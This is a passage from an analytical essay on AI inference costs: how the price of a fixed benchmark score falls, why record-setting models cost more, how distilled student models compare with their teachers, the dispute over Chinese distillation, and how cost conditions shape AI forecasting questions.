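| Gundlach and colleagues | 5× to 10× | Whole benchmark runs, undominated models |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 5× to 10× | Judgment from several sources |
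| Roodman, September 2026 | 13× | Cheapest way to reach each score |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | 1.7× | Tokens across the market, adjusted for quality |

For a user who can switch to the cheapest suitable model, a reasonable central estimate is that the price of a given score falls about 10× a year. The evidence comes mostly from exam questions, which are short and have answers that a program can check. Nobody has shown that longer work gets cheaper at the same rate. *The Price of Intelligence* concludes that researchers need monthly token counts to tell whether the price of completed work has fallen.

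### Why the record keeps getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the best available model, which rose 3× to 18× a year on their three benchmarks even as token prices generally fell. The cost rose because setting records takes larger models and longer reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a one-point improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much to run as the old one.

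Suppose the record model costs $100 to run today, and each year the cost of a fixed score falls tenfold while the cost of the record triples. In a year, today's score will cost $10 and the new record $300. A customer who always buys the best model will pay three times as much, while one who is happy with today's quality will save 90%. The new record model will cost 30 times as much as the cheapest way to match its predecessor.

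The range of 3× to 18× is rough because it is based on only seven record-setting models for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks. The early o3 run on ARC-AGI-1, which cost thousands of dollars per task, is an extreme case of the same pattern.

Some of the progress in scores therefore reflects higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues measured the yearly rise in scores with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. Among undominated models on GPQA-Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year without the adjustment and by 0.68 with it, so about half of the progress went along with higher spending. Starting from a score of 50%, these rates lead to scores of 79% and 66% a year later.

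Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. The record advanced only 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend on AIME and only 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified. On AIME, models limited to $0.10 were also only about three months behind models limited to $1.00. If prices fell steadily by about 10× a year, the gap should have been a full year.

The average cost of running a benchmark rose on GPQA-Diamond and stayed roughly flat on SWE-bench Verified, where testing some models now costs thousands of dollars. Tokens became cheaper, but developers used the savings to build models that think for longer. The high cost of running these models makes independent testing hard for university groups. It may also slow development, because reinforcement learning requires models to generate huge numbers of attempts, each costing about as much as an attempt in an evaluation.

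### Long agent tasks

An agent works through a task in many steps, and at each step the model rereads the history of the earlier ones. If every step adds *k* tokens to the history, a task with *n* steps requires the model to read about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. A ten-step task requires 55*k* tokens and a hundred-step task requires 5,050*k*, about 90 times as many. Providers cache the history and charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for rereading it. Caching lowers the cost, but the cost of rereading still grows at the same rate with the number of steps unless the agent also shortens its history. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, cached tokens were a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified and a negligible part of the cost of GPQA-Diamond.

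The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this kind of cost will be a lasting burden. As Epoch AI summarizes his argument, reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers benefit only if they pay for more tokens each time. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for inference on every task.

Ord also compared the gains from reinforcement learning with those from longer thinking, using two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. Matching the gain from inference with training alone would take two such steps, or 10,000 times as much compute.

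In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that longer outputs matter but disputes the figure. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, and Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Reinforcement learning methods have also improved since o1. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as many points per unit of compute as an older one, though in much smaller experiments than OpenAI's.

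Gundlach and colleagues' results count somewhat against Ord here. They suspect that reinforcement learning drove much of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the two benchmarks where higher spending explained least. If the gains from reinforcement learning always came through longer outputs, higher spending should have explained more of that progress. But the AIME questions are short, and the data on software tasks are too sparse to settle the question.

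Ord also studied how the cost of running AI agents changed as they managed longer tasks. The tasks came from METR, a nonprofit that rates agents by the length of task they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI objects that every model in the comparison was state of the art when it came out. Such a comparison shows the cost of setting records, but not how cheaply a later model could do a task that an earlier one had already managed.

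Epoch AI imagines an AI that is the first to copy the web interface of a complex economic model, for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI gives two reasons why this might not happen. Models below a certain size may be unable to act as general agents, and small models trained on the outputs of larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

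Ord is probably right that costs are rising for buyers of the newest capability, but wrong about the cost of a fixed task. The evidence for falling prices is weakest for long tasks. Roodman's five benchmarks include none, and SWE-bench Verified, the only test of agents in Gundlach and colleagues' study, gave the widest interval. But better performance on long tasks does not always cost more, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

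### Prices and costs

All of these studies use prices, which include the seller's margin. The margin can shrink or grow while the technology stays the same.

Margins can be large when a product is new. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, since no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. Du assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models cost about the same to run, but outsiders don't know whether either is true. Still, a 27-fold gap is hard to explain by costs alone. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% in three years, so competition has had time to push prices down.

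If falling margins explain part of the decline, that part will end when prices get close to cost. Savings from better algorithms could continue after that, so the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms may be a better guide to the long run than the full 5× to 10×. Epoch AI looked for signs of shrinking margins in 2025 and found no clear evidence.

Prices can also be below cost. Gundlach and colleagues removed models listed at zero dollars, which they treated as promotional offers. Low but nonzero prices set below cost to win customers are harder to spot, and they would make the technology look more efficient than it is.

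Du also found that, across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher token price, and takes this as a sign that companies pass on only part of what they spent on training. But if developers scale models and training text together, running cost per token grows with the square root of training compute, so prices would rise by about 0.5% even with no markup. The data fit both explanations, and the relationship is barely statistically significant.

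Some prices have gone up. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, and OpenAI later charged $150 per million input tokens for o1-pro. Du divides models into price tiers and finds that token prices in the cheapest tier halve every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show almost no trend. Part of this difference comes from how the tiers are defined. A flagship is any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below that leaves the group and no longer lowers its average.

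## Where distilled reasoners sit on each frontier

Distillation is one reason it gets cheaper to match scores that earlier models reached. How much it counts as progress depends on which cost you consider, and the developers of a few distilled reasoners have published enough to check.

Developers distill in two ways. In off-policy distillation, they collect a fixed set of the teacher's answers and train the student to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, so the student learns from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second method as reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the teacher instead of a program that checks the final answer. Off-policy distillation needs only the teacher's text, which any customer can buy. On-policy distillation usually needs the teacher's probabilities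 for text that the student wrote. Sellers of closed models seldom provide these, so developers mostly use this method with open-weight teachers or their own models.

### DeepSeek's R1 students

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller students. It had made them by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives these scores for two of the students, with OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model on sale at the time, for comparison:

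| | R1 (teacher) | 32B student | 14B student | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 69.7% | 79.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 75.7% |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 32 billion | 14 billion | undisclosed |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion | 14 billion | undisclosed |

Neither student set a record. The larger one needed 21 times less memory than R1 but almost as much arithmetic per token, because R1 uses only a small part of its network for each token and the student uses its whole network. Only the 14B student needed much less of both than R1.

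Distillation also saves less training compute than it appears to, because the students start from models that other developers have already pre-trained. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for the 32B student's base model, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Still, DeepSeek couldn't easily have matched the distilled model's score without distillation. When it applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32B model, without training it on R1's solutions, the model reached only 47% on AIME.

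### Nemotron-Cascade 2

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more economical student, made at Nvidia. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for its main teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The team started from a model Nvidia had already pre-trained and trained it on solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The examples included 4.4 million in competition mathematics and 816,000 in writing and checking proofs. The team then used reinforcement learning, mostly on one subject area at a time.

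The student scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold level at that year's international olympiad in programming and at the world finals for university programming teams, where it solved 10 of 12 problems. Among open-weight models, only its main teacher had done this before.

Parameter counts alone may understate what these medals cost. For the programming olympiad, Yang and colleagues used test-time scaling, or extra computation when the model runs, so a low cost per token need not mean a low cost per medal. The problems had been public for months when the model came out. A former gold medalist on the team graded all but one of the mathematics solutions. A language model graded the other because it was too laborious for a person to check.

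Outside contests the student did less well. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released a few weeks earlier, also has 3 billion active parameters, so the two need about the same arithmetic per token:

| Benchmark | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 76.1 | 84.2 |
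| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 21.1 | 40.5 |

The student scored higher than Qwen on programming problems. On the other four tests, Qwen scored higher with no more active parameters, though its lead on AIME could be noise. Yang and colleagues attribute the student's weakness to too little knowledge in pre-training and too little reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. The student compares even less well with the record scores, since Qwen was itself a small model and far from the best of its date.

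### Inkling-Small

The best documented student of the summer of 2026 is Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the company trained an early version partly by on-policy distillation from its larger model, Inkling, and then continued with two weeks of reinforcement learning on agentic coding. The student ended up ahead of its teacher on several tests:

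| | Inkling-Small | Inkling (teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 12 billion | 41 billion |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, rating) | 1269 | 1238 |
| Output tokens per GDPval task | 23,000 | 28,600 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, rating) | 917 | 839 |
| Output tokens per Briefcase task | 29,000 | 52,200 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 15.5% | 23.7% |

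The student costs less to run because it does less arithmetic per token and writes fewer tokens. At 2 × *N* FLOP per token, it used about a quarter of its teacher's computation on GDPval and a sixth on Briefcase. It did much worse on the banking test, and Thinking Machines says Inkling is still better on knowledge and factual accuracy.

Training compute can only be estimated. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the teacher was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the student was trained on as much text, its own pre-training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of the teacher's.

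Inkling-Small held a narrower position when compared with the whole field. It scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Opus 5, the top model that August, scored 63. It was on the frontier of score against parameters, but GPT-5.6 Sol dominated it on output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Sol's price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, against an average of about $0.22 for Inkling-Small. On cost per task, Inkling-Small's main rival was DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which was cheaper and scored higher.

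Small models scored poorly on the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 for Inkling 2 Small, up 18 points from Inkling-Small, which implies a score of 13 for the older model.

| Model | Index in summer 2026 | Index since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 57 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 | 20 |
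| Inkling-Small | 40 | 13 |

Most of the new index relies on private tests or held-out answers. The small models may have fallen because the tasks are harder, or because their developers had prepared them for the public tests. Models without a disclosed teacher fell too. A distilled model's distance from the record score can nearly double when the test changes.

By November, no model disclosed as distilled was visible on the frontier of score against cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models made up most of that frontier, and Anthropic's and Meta's the rest. These companies may well distill their small models from their own large ones, but outsiders can't tell which models are distilled.

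### Less training, dearer answers

Scher's study of catch-up rates compares two Alibaba models and shows that a model can improve on one cost while getting worse on another. Scher does not present either model as distilled, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether they are.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 72 billion | about 3 billion |
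| Output tokens on the index | 8.5 million | about 60 million |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Cost of running the index | about $3.40 | about $38 |

The newer model came out 7.5 months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. It also cost about 11 times as much to run, because it is a reasoning model and wrote seven times as many tokens. At Alibaba's own price of $2.40 per million tokens, it would have cost $151 to run. Before post-training, the two models were about equally capable, so much of the newer model's lead probably came from teaching it to reason at length.

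The newer model costs more partly because of its price per token. It has 3 billion active parameters, so its 60 million tokens take about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a third of the roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ that the older model used for 8.5 million tokens. Scher notes that prices for the same model vary widely between hosting companies and suspects that the newer one is cheaper to serve per token than its price implies, but a buyer in 2025 would still have paid more to use it.

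### Can a student set a record?

If a student trained on its teacher's outputs can at best match the teacher, distillation would move only the cost-capability frontier. The teacher has already been run, so the record is at least as high as its score. The student could then reach an existing score at lower cost, but it couldn't set a new record.

Experiments with pure distillation mostly support this. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used on-policy distillation to train students of 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, then tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. When the teacher answered without a long chain of reasoning, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of its accuracy on a single try. When the teacher reasoned at length, they reached only 76%, 46% and 34%. Many attempts by the smallest reasoning students never reached an answer.

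The experiments also suggest that distillation mainly made the students reliable at problems they had sometimes solved before. For most students, the share of problems solved at least once in several tries changed by about 0.1 or less. In all 27 comparisons, the trained student's accuracy on one try stayed below the share that the untrained student could already solve in several. A small student is thus limited by both its teacher's ability and its own capacity, and for very small students, capacity seems to be the first limit they reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related effect, the small model learnability gap, in which small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long chains of thought.

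#### When the student has more than one source

The argument fails if the student learns from anything besides one teacher. Inkling-Small did, and it passed Inkling on reasoning and agentic coding. Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation, because a program that checks answers can reward a solution the teacher would never have found. But Thinking Machines also changed the pre-training data mix and other parts of the recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. Inkling-Small's lead on Humanity's Last Exam was only two points.

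A distilled student can outscore its teacher without setting a record. Inkling, the teacher, scored 41 on the summer index, 22 points below the leader, so its student had a lot of room to improve without coming near the absolute frontier. To set a record this way, a company would have to distill from the best model in the world and then surpass it. The companies that could do this don't publish their training recipes.

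A student can also have several teachers. After training their model on other companies' solutions, Yang and colleagues added on-policy distillation during reinforcement learning, using the best intermediate versions of their own model as teachers. Each version was strongest in one subject, and training on a new subject had damaged skills in others. Suppose one version scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 in mathematics and 90 in coding. A student that scores 85 in both is worse than the better teacher in each subject, but it averages 85 while each teacher averages 75. Distillation alone could therefore set a record on a benchmark that averages many subjects.

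*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) tests something similar on one narrow task, predicting which parts of a text hold readers' attention. The researchers combined the judgments of five frontier models, which was more accurate than using any one of them. They then distilled the combination into a student with 8 billion parameters. The student kept 90% of the combination's advantage at a cost of a few hundredths of a cent per document. It matched the best single model but was slightly less accurate than the combination. A student with 150 million parameters kept 63% of the advantage and was clearly less accurate than the best single model.

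Secrecy creates another exception. A company can keep its strongest model private and sell a student distilled from it. The student may then be the best model that outsiders have tested, even though the company's private model scores higher.

#### When the student gets several tries

A cheap model that tries many times can beat an expensive one that tries once. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the smallest student, without long reasoning, solved about 33% of problems on a single try, compared with 59.5% for its teacher. If each try had the same chance on every problem, three tries would solve about 70%. Real retries help less because a model tends to keep failing on the same problems. Still, the gap between student and teacher was smaller in coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one try, than in single-try accuracy. On grade-school word problems, students of every size came close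 to the teacher's coverage.

The extra tries help only if the user can tell which one is right. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures on a banking benchmark and, in one configuration, routed difficult situations to a larger model. The result matched a frontier model at 7% of its inference cost. This method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. Banking procedures have clear rules for what counts as success, which much other work lacks. The 7% figure also leaves out the developers' time.

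Repeated attempts by a student also raise the absolute frontier less than the budget-capped one. The teacher can make repeated attempts too, and in the same experiments it solved 87% of problems in several tries. Since the absolute frontier ignores cost, the fair comparison is between both models at their best, which the teacher usually wins. The student's repeated attempts raise the budget-capped frontier because someone with a few cents per task can afford ten tries by the student and none by the teacher.

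#### When the student frees computers for its successor

Cheap models might indirectly help a company set the next record, because serving customers with a distilled model takes fewer chips and leaves more for training. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, scores about as high as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task, although OpenAI has not said that it distilled Sol from Astra.

Suppose a company spends half its compute on customers and half on training, and a cheaper model cuts the customers' share to 15% of what it was. The training budget then grows by a factor of 1.85. At the slopes Ho and colleagues estimated from the Llama models, that adds 0.07 to 0.12 points on a scale where the best models gain 0.55 a year, or one and a half to three months of progress. This modest gain assumes that customers don't use more when the price falls, though they generally do. I know of no published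 measurement of how much compute has moved from customers to training in this way, so the effect on record scores is plausible but unproven.

### Three ways to count the compute

How much training compute a student saves depends on which steps one counts. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses it to generate training data with 10²³ FLOP, which is about 500 billion tokens if the teacher has 100 billion active parameters. The developer then trains a student on that data with 10²⁴ FLOP.

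| What counts | Total | Compared with an undistilled model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training run | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10 times less |
| The run and the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 times less |
| The run, the data and the teacher | 1.011 × 10²⁶ | 10 times more |

Which total applies depends on what is already available. For someone who can download the finished data, it is the student's training run alone. For someone who can query the teacher, it is the run plus the data. If no suitable teacher exists yet, the full total applies, including the teacher. In most cases, adding the data barely changes the total, while adding the teacher raises it a hundredfold.

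A developer can also spread the teacher's training compute over many students. In this example, training the teacher and 12 students takes 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than training 12 undistilled models at 10²⁵ FLOP each. With 11 students, distillation still takes more compute than training 11 undistilled models. Customers usually use the teacher directly as well, so the students don't have to justify all of its training compute.

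The estimates above put Inkling-Small at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the teacher and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with it. With the teacher included, Inkling-Small took more compute than Inkling did. The same issue arises for students built on another developer's pre-trained model. The 32B student of R1, for example, drew on two large training runs by two companies.

### Should progress estimates include students?

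Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the main analysis in their *Rosetta Stone* paper because they wanted to know how a model's score depends on the compute of its final training run, and distillation brings in compute from elsewhere. They acknowledged that removing every distilled model is difficult because developers often don't disclose distillation.

Scher kept distilled models in the analysis and called excluding them unprincipled. Developers will by default use existing models to write data, supervise training and even help with research, so a forecast of how cheaply somebody can repeat last year's result should assume that help. Scher grants that the help may not always be available. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

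Whether to include distilled models depends on the measurement. To estimate the slope of score against compute, a researcher has to exclude them, or the slope will mix the student's compute with the teacher's. To estimate the catch-up rate, a researcher should include them, because distillation is among the cheapest ways to catch up. It would be a mistake to apply a rate that includes distilled models to the next record score, because no teacher exists at that level.

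The size of the disagreement is uncertain. Ho and colleagues got similar results when they added the distilled models back. Epoch AI notes that studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, and takes this as a reason to doubt that distillation explains most of it. But researchers can remove only models known to be distilled. If many of the rest are distilled too, both versions of the analysis include distilled models and will give similar results.

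A reader of Scher's study argued that if cheap distillation explains the fast catch-up, a group without access to a strong teacher model can't reproduce a capability at anything near the same low price, so the spread of dangerous abilities is easier to contain than the headline rate implies. This applies only to teacher models that their developers keep private.

### The dispute over Chinese models

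In 2026, how much distillation explains China's catching up with US AI became a diplomatic question. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to show that distillation was moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

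A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

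The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of the progress it accounts for. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Neither case shows what the same models would have scored without American help. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

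Results at the top of the field are consistent with both distillation and engineering playing a part. Distilling from a leading model can bring a follower close to it, but the evidence on student models suggests that they seldom surpass their teachers, so any further gains have to come from engineering. Chinese models such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash have also led on price, which good distillation or good engineering could explain equally well.

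The size of the gap also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the lead of closed models over open-weight ones grew from 3 points to 12 under its October index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Open-weight and Chinese are different categories, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. If public tests overstated how well the trailing models perform relative to the leaders, part of the narrowing that both sides are trying to explain did not happen.

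American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. For example, an American company trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 largely on a Chinese model's solutions.

American companies are now trying to prevent distillation of their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats the practice as a safety problem and describes measures to protect the model's exact reasoning and detect coordinated campaigns. If these measures work and Chinese models then fall behind, the American official's view will gain support. But Washington announced further limits on chip sales in the same month, which could also explain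 Chinese models falling behind.

### If no new teacher appeared

If the record stopped rising, scores above it would remain unattainable at any price, whatever happened to students. The cost of scores below it would keep falling for some time, because existing teachers would still be available. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3.2 after its release, and very small students may not need newer teachers, since they learn better from short reasoning than from the long chains of the strongest models.

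Even without any gain from new teachers, other sources of savings would continue. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 1.43-fold yearly fall in price to better hardware. For the best open-weight models on science questions, they attributed a further fall of about 3.2-fold a year to algorithms, a category that includes distillation. If their split is right, prices would fall between 1.4-fold and 4.6-fold a year.

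Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) describes a model that runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token, so that 3.1 billion weights do the work of 5.4 billion. The model matched Qwen 3.8 27B on the October index at a sixth of the cost per task, $0.59 against $3.53, and took 9 minutes instead of 38. It was on the frontier of score against parameters but not of score against cost, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 to its 20 and cost $0.15.

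The decline would probably still slow. The price of a score tends to fall fastest just after a model first reaches it, when only a large, expensive system can do the job. Without new records, no scores would be at that early stage, and developers could only try to reproduce old scores in models already close to the size where students stop learning. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers in their field waiting for breakthroughs by whoever trains the stronger models.

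## Which frontier a forecast should track

A question such as "When will AI be able to do this job?" has several possible answers, because the job may become possible, cheap and widely available in different years. Two forecasters can give different dates simply because they read the question differently. Most questions of this kind fall into one of four groups:

| What the forecast is about | What to track |
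|---|---|
| When any system first does X | The absolute frontier |
| When X costs less than human labor | The minimum cost of a human-level score, compared with the wage |
| When many groups can train a system that does X | The first such system's training compute and the catch-up rate |
| How much automated AI research speeds up progress | The quality of the best AI researchers and the number of copies a company can run |

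### The first success

A forecasting question about the first success should include a spending limit, because repeated attempts can keep raising a score, as they did for o3. In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on one try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Whether AlphaCode could reach 30% depends on whether a million retries count. A forecaster can settle this in advance by setting a large but finite budget.

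Falling costs are a poor guide to when a model will first succeed at a task. METR cites a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, who compared how successive models' scores rise with spending. The newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. If an older model can't do a task at any price, the price trend on easier tasks is little help in predicting when a newer one will.

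The forecast also needs a growth rate, and the catch-up rate is the wrong one. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 4.5 a year on tasks such as software engineering, and that training compute would grow 3.5× a year. Together they give about 16× a year. At that rate, if X needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, it is about 2.5 years away. Replacing the 4.5× with Scher's highest catch-up estimate, 60× a year, would raise the combined rate to 210× and put X only 1.3 years away. Greenblatt's 4.5× is a rough guess from May 2025, and he was open to substantially higher figures, but using the catch-up rate would shorten any forecast built this way.

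### What well-known questions assume about cost

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, asked about "high-level machine intelligence". By its definition, reprinted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), this exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

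This definition requires that machines be able to do every task at human level for less than a human costs. The date therefore depends on the last task to meet that condition, even if AI became cheaper at most tasks many years earlier. The definition doesn't require anyone to sell or use the machines. It also doesn't specify whether the cost of training counts, which matters little for work that AI does millions of times but could make up most of the cost of a rare task.

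Small differences in such questions can change the answers a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether the question gave a year and asked for the probability of a milestone by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year. Neither comparison shows how much a cost condition alone would change the answers.

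The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by cost. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, with "an inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

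The panel forecast the year in which most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. A footnote in the same post describes the AGI question with no cost limit and with top human performance as the standard, which is a different event.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, which have no cost condition. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as "the task duration (measured by human expert completion time)" at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The hours describe the task's difficulty and do not limit the agent's time or spending. People often misread the figure as the time a model can work alone. In a January note on the measure's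 limitations, METR (2026) instead describes it in terms of the human labor the model could replace.

METR sets token limits high enough that success rates stop rising, so its time horizons come close to the absolute frontier for the public models it tests. According to METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute capped agents at 2.5 million tokens because they otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The institute's horizons therefore describe a budget-capped frontier and don't belong in the same trend line as METR's.

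| Measure | Standard | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Human workers, on every task | Must be cheaper than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90th-percentile professionals, on 90% of non-physical tasks | Up to 5 times the human cost |
| METR's time horizon | Tasks that take experts a given time | None, beyond a high token limit |
| UK AI Security Institute's time horizon | Tasks that take experts a given time | 2.5 million tokens |

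A 40-hour time horizon would mean that AI succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that would take a person a working week. It doesn't account for whether the AI spends $5 or $50,000 on a task. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The horizon has moved faster than forecasters expected. In April and May 2026, the institute's median expert predicted that the best 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

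### From first to affordable

A forecast of when a capability will first appear can be turned into a forecast of when it will be affordable. Let *c₀* be the cost per task of the first system that does X, and suppose the cost of doing X falls by a factor of *d* every year. After *t* years it is *c₀*/*dᵗ*. Setting this equal to *c₁*, the most that users would pay, and solving for *t* gives the lag:

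lag in years = log(*c₀* / *c₁*) / log(*d*)

Suppose the first system costs $3,000 per task and a person does the same work for $30. The system's cost has to fall by a factor of 100 to match the person's. That takes 4.2 years if the cost falls 3× a year, 2.0 years at 10× and 1.35 years at 30×.

| First cost divided by affordable cost | 3× a year | 10× a year | 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.68 |
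| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 | 2.03 |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the first cost, so an error in that cost has a limited effect on the lag. If costs fall 10× a year, guessing $30,000 instead of $3,000 adds one year. The formula also converts dates between cost conditions. At the same rate, a system that costs five times as much as a person will match the human cost in about eight months, so the institute's limit gives a date only about eight months earlier than a rule of equal cost would. At 3× a year, the difference is about 18 months.

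The formula overestimated how long costs would take to fall in two past cases, because costs tend to fall fastest just after a first success. At 10× a year, the cost of matching o3's record of 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 should have taken 3.4 years to fall from $4,560 to $1.88 per task, but it took 14 months. Starting from o3's cheaper run, at $26 per task, the formula gives 2.2 years for the fall to $0.17, which also took no more than 14 months.

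#### When the formula fails

A negative result means the first system to do X is already cheap enough, so the two dates are the same and a forecaster needs to track only the absolute frontier. This may be common for small jobs, because agents already tend to outperform people on low budgets.

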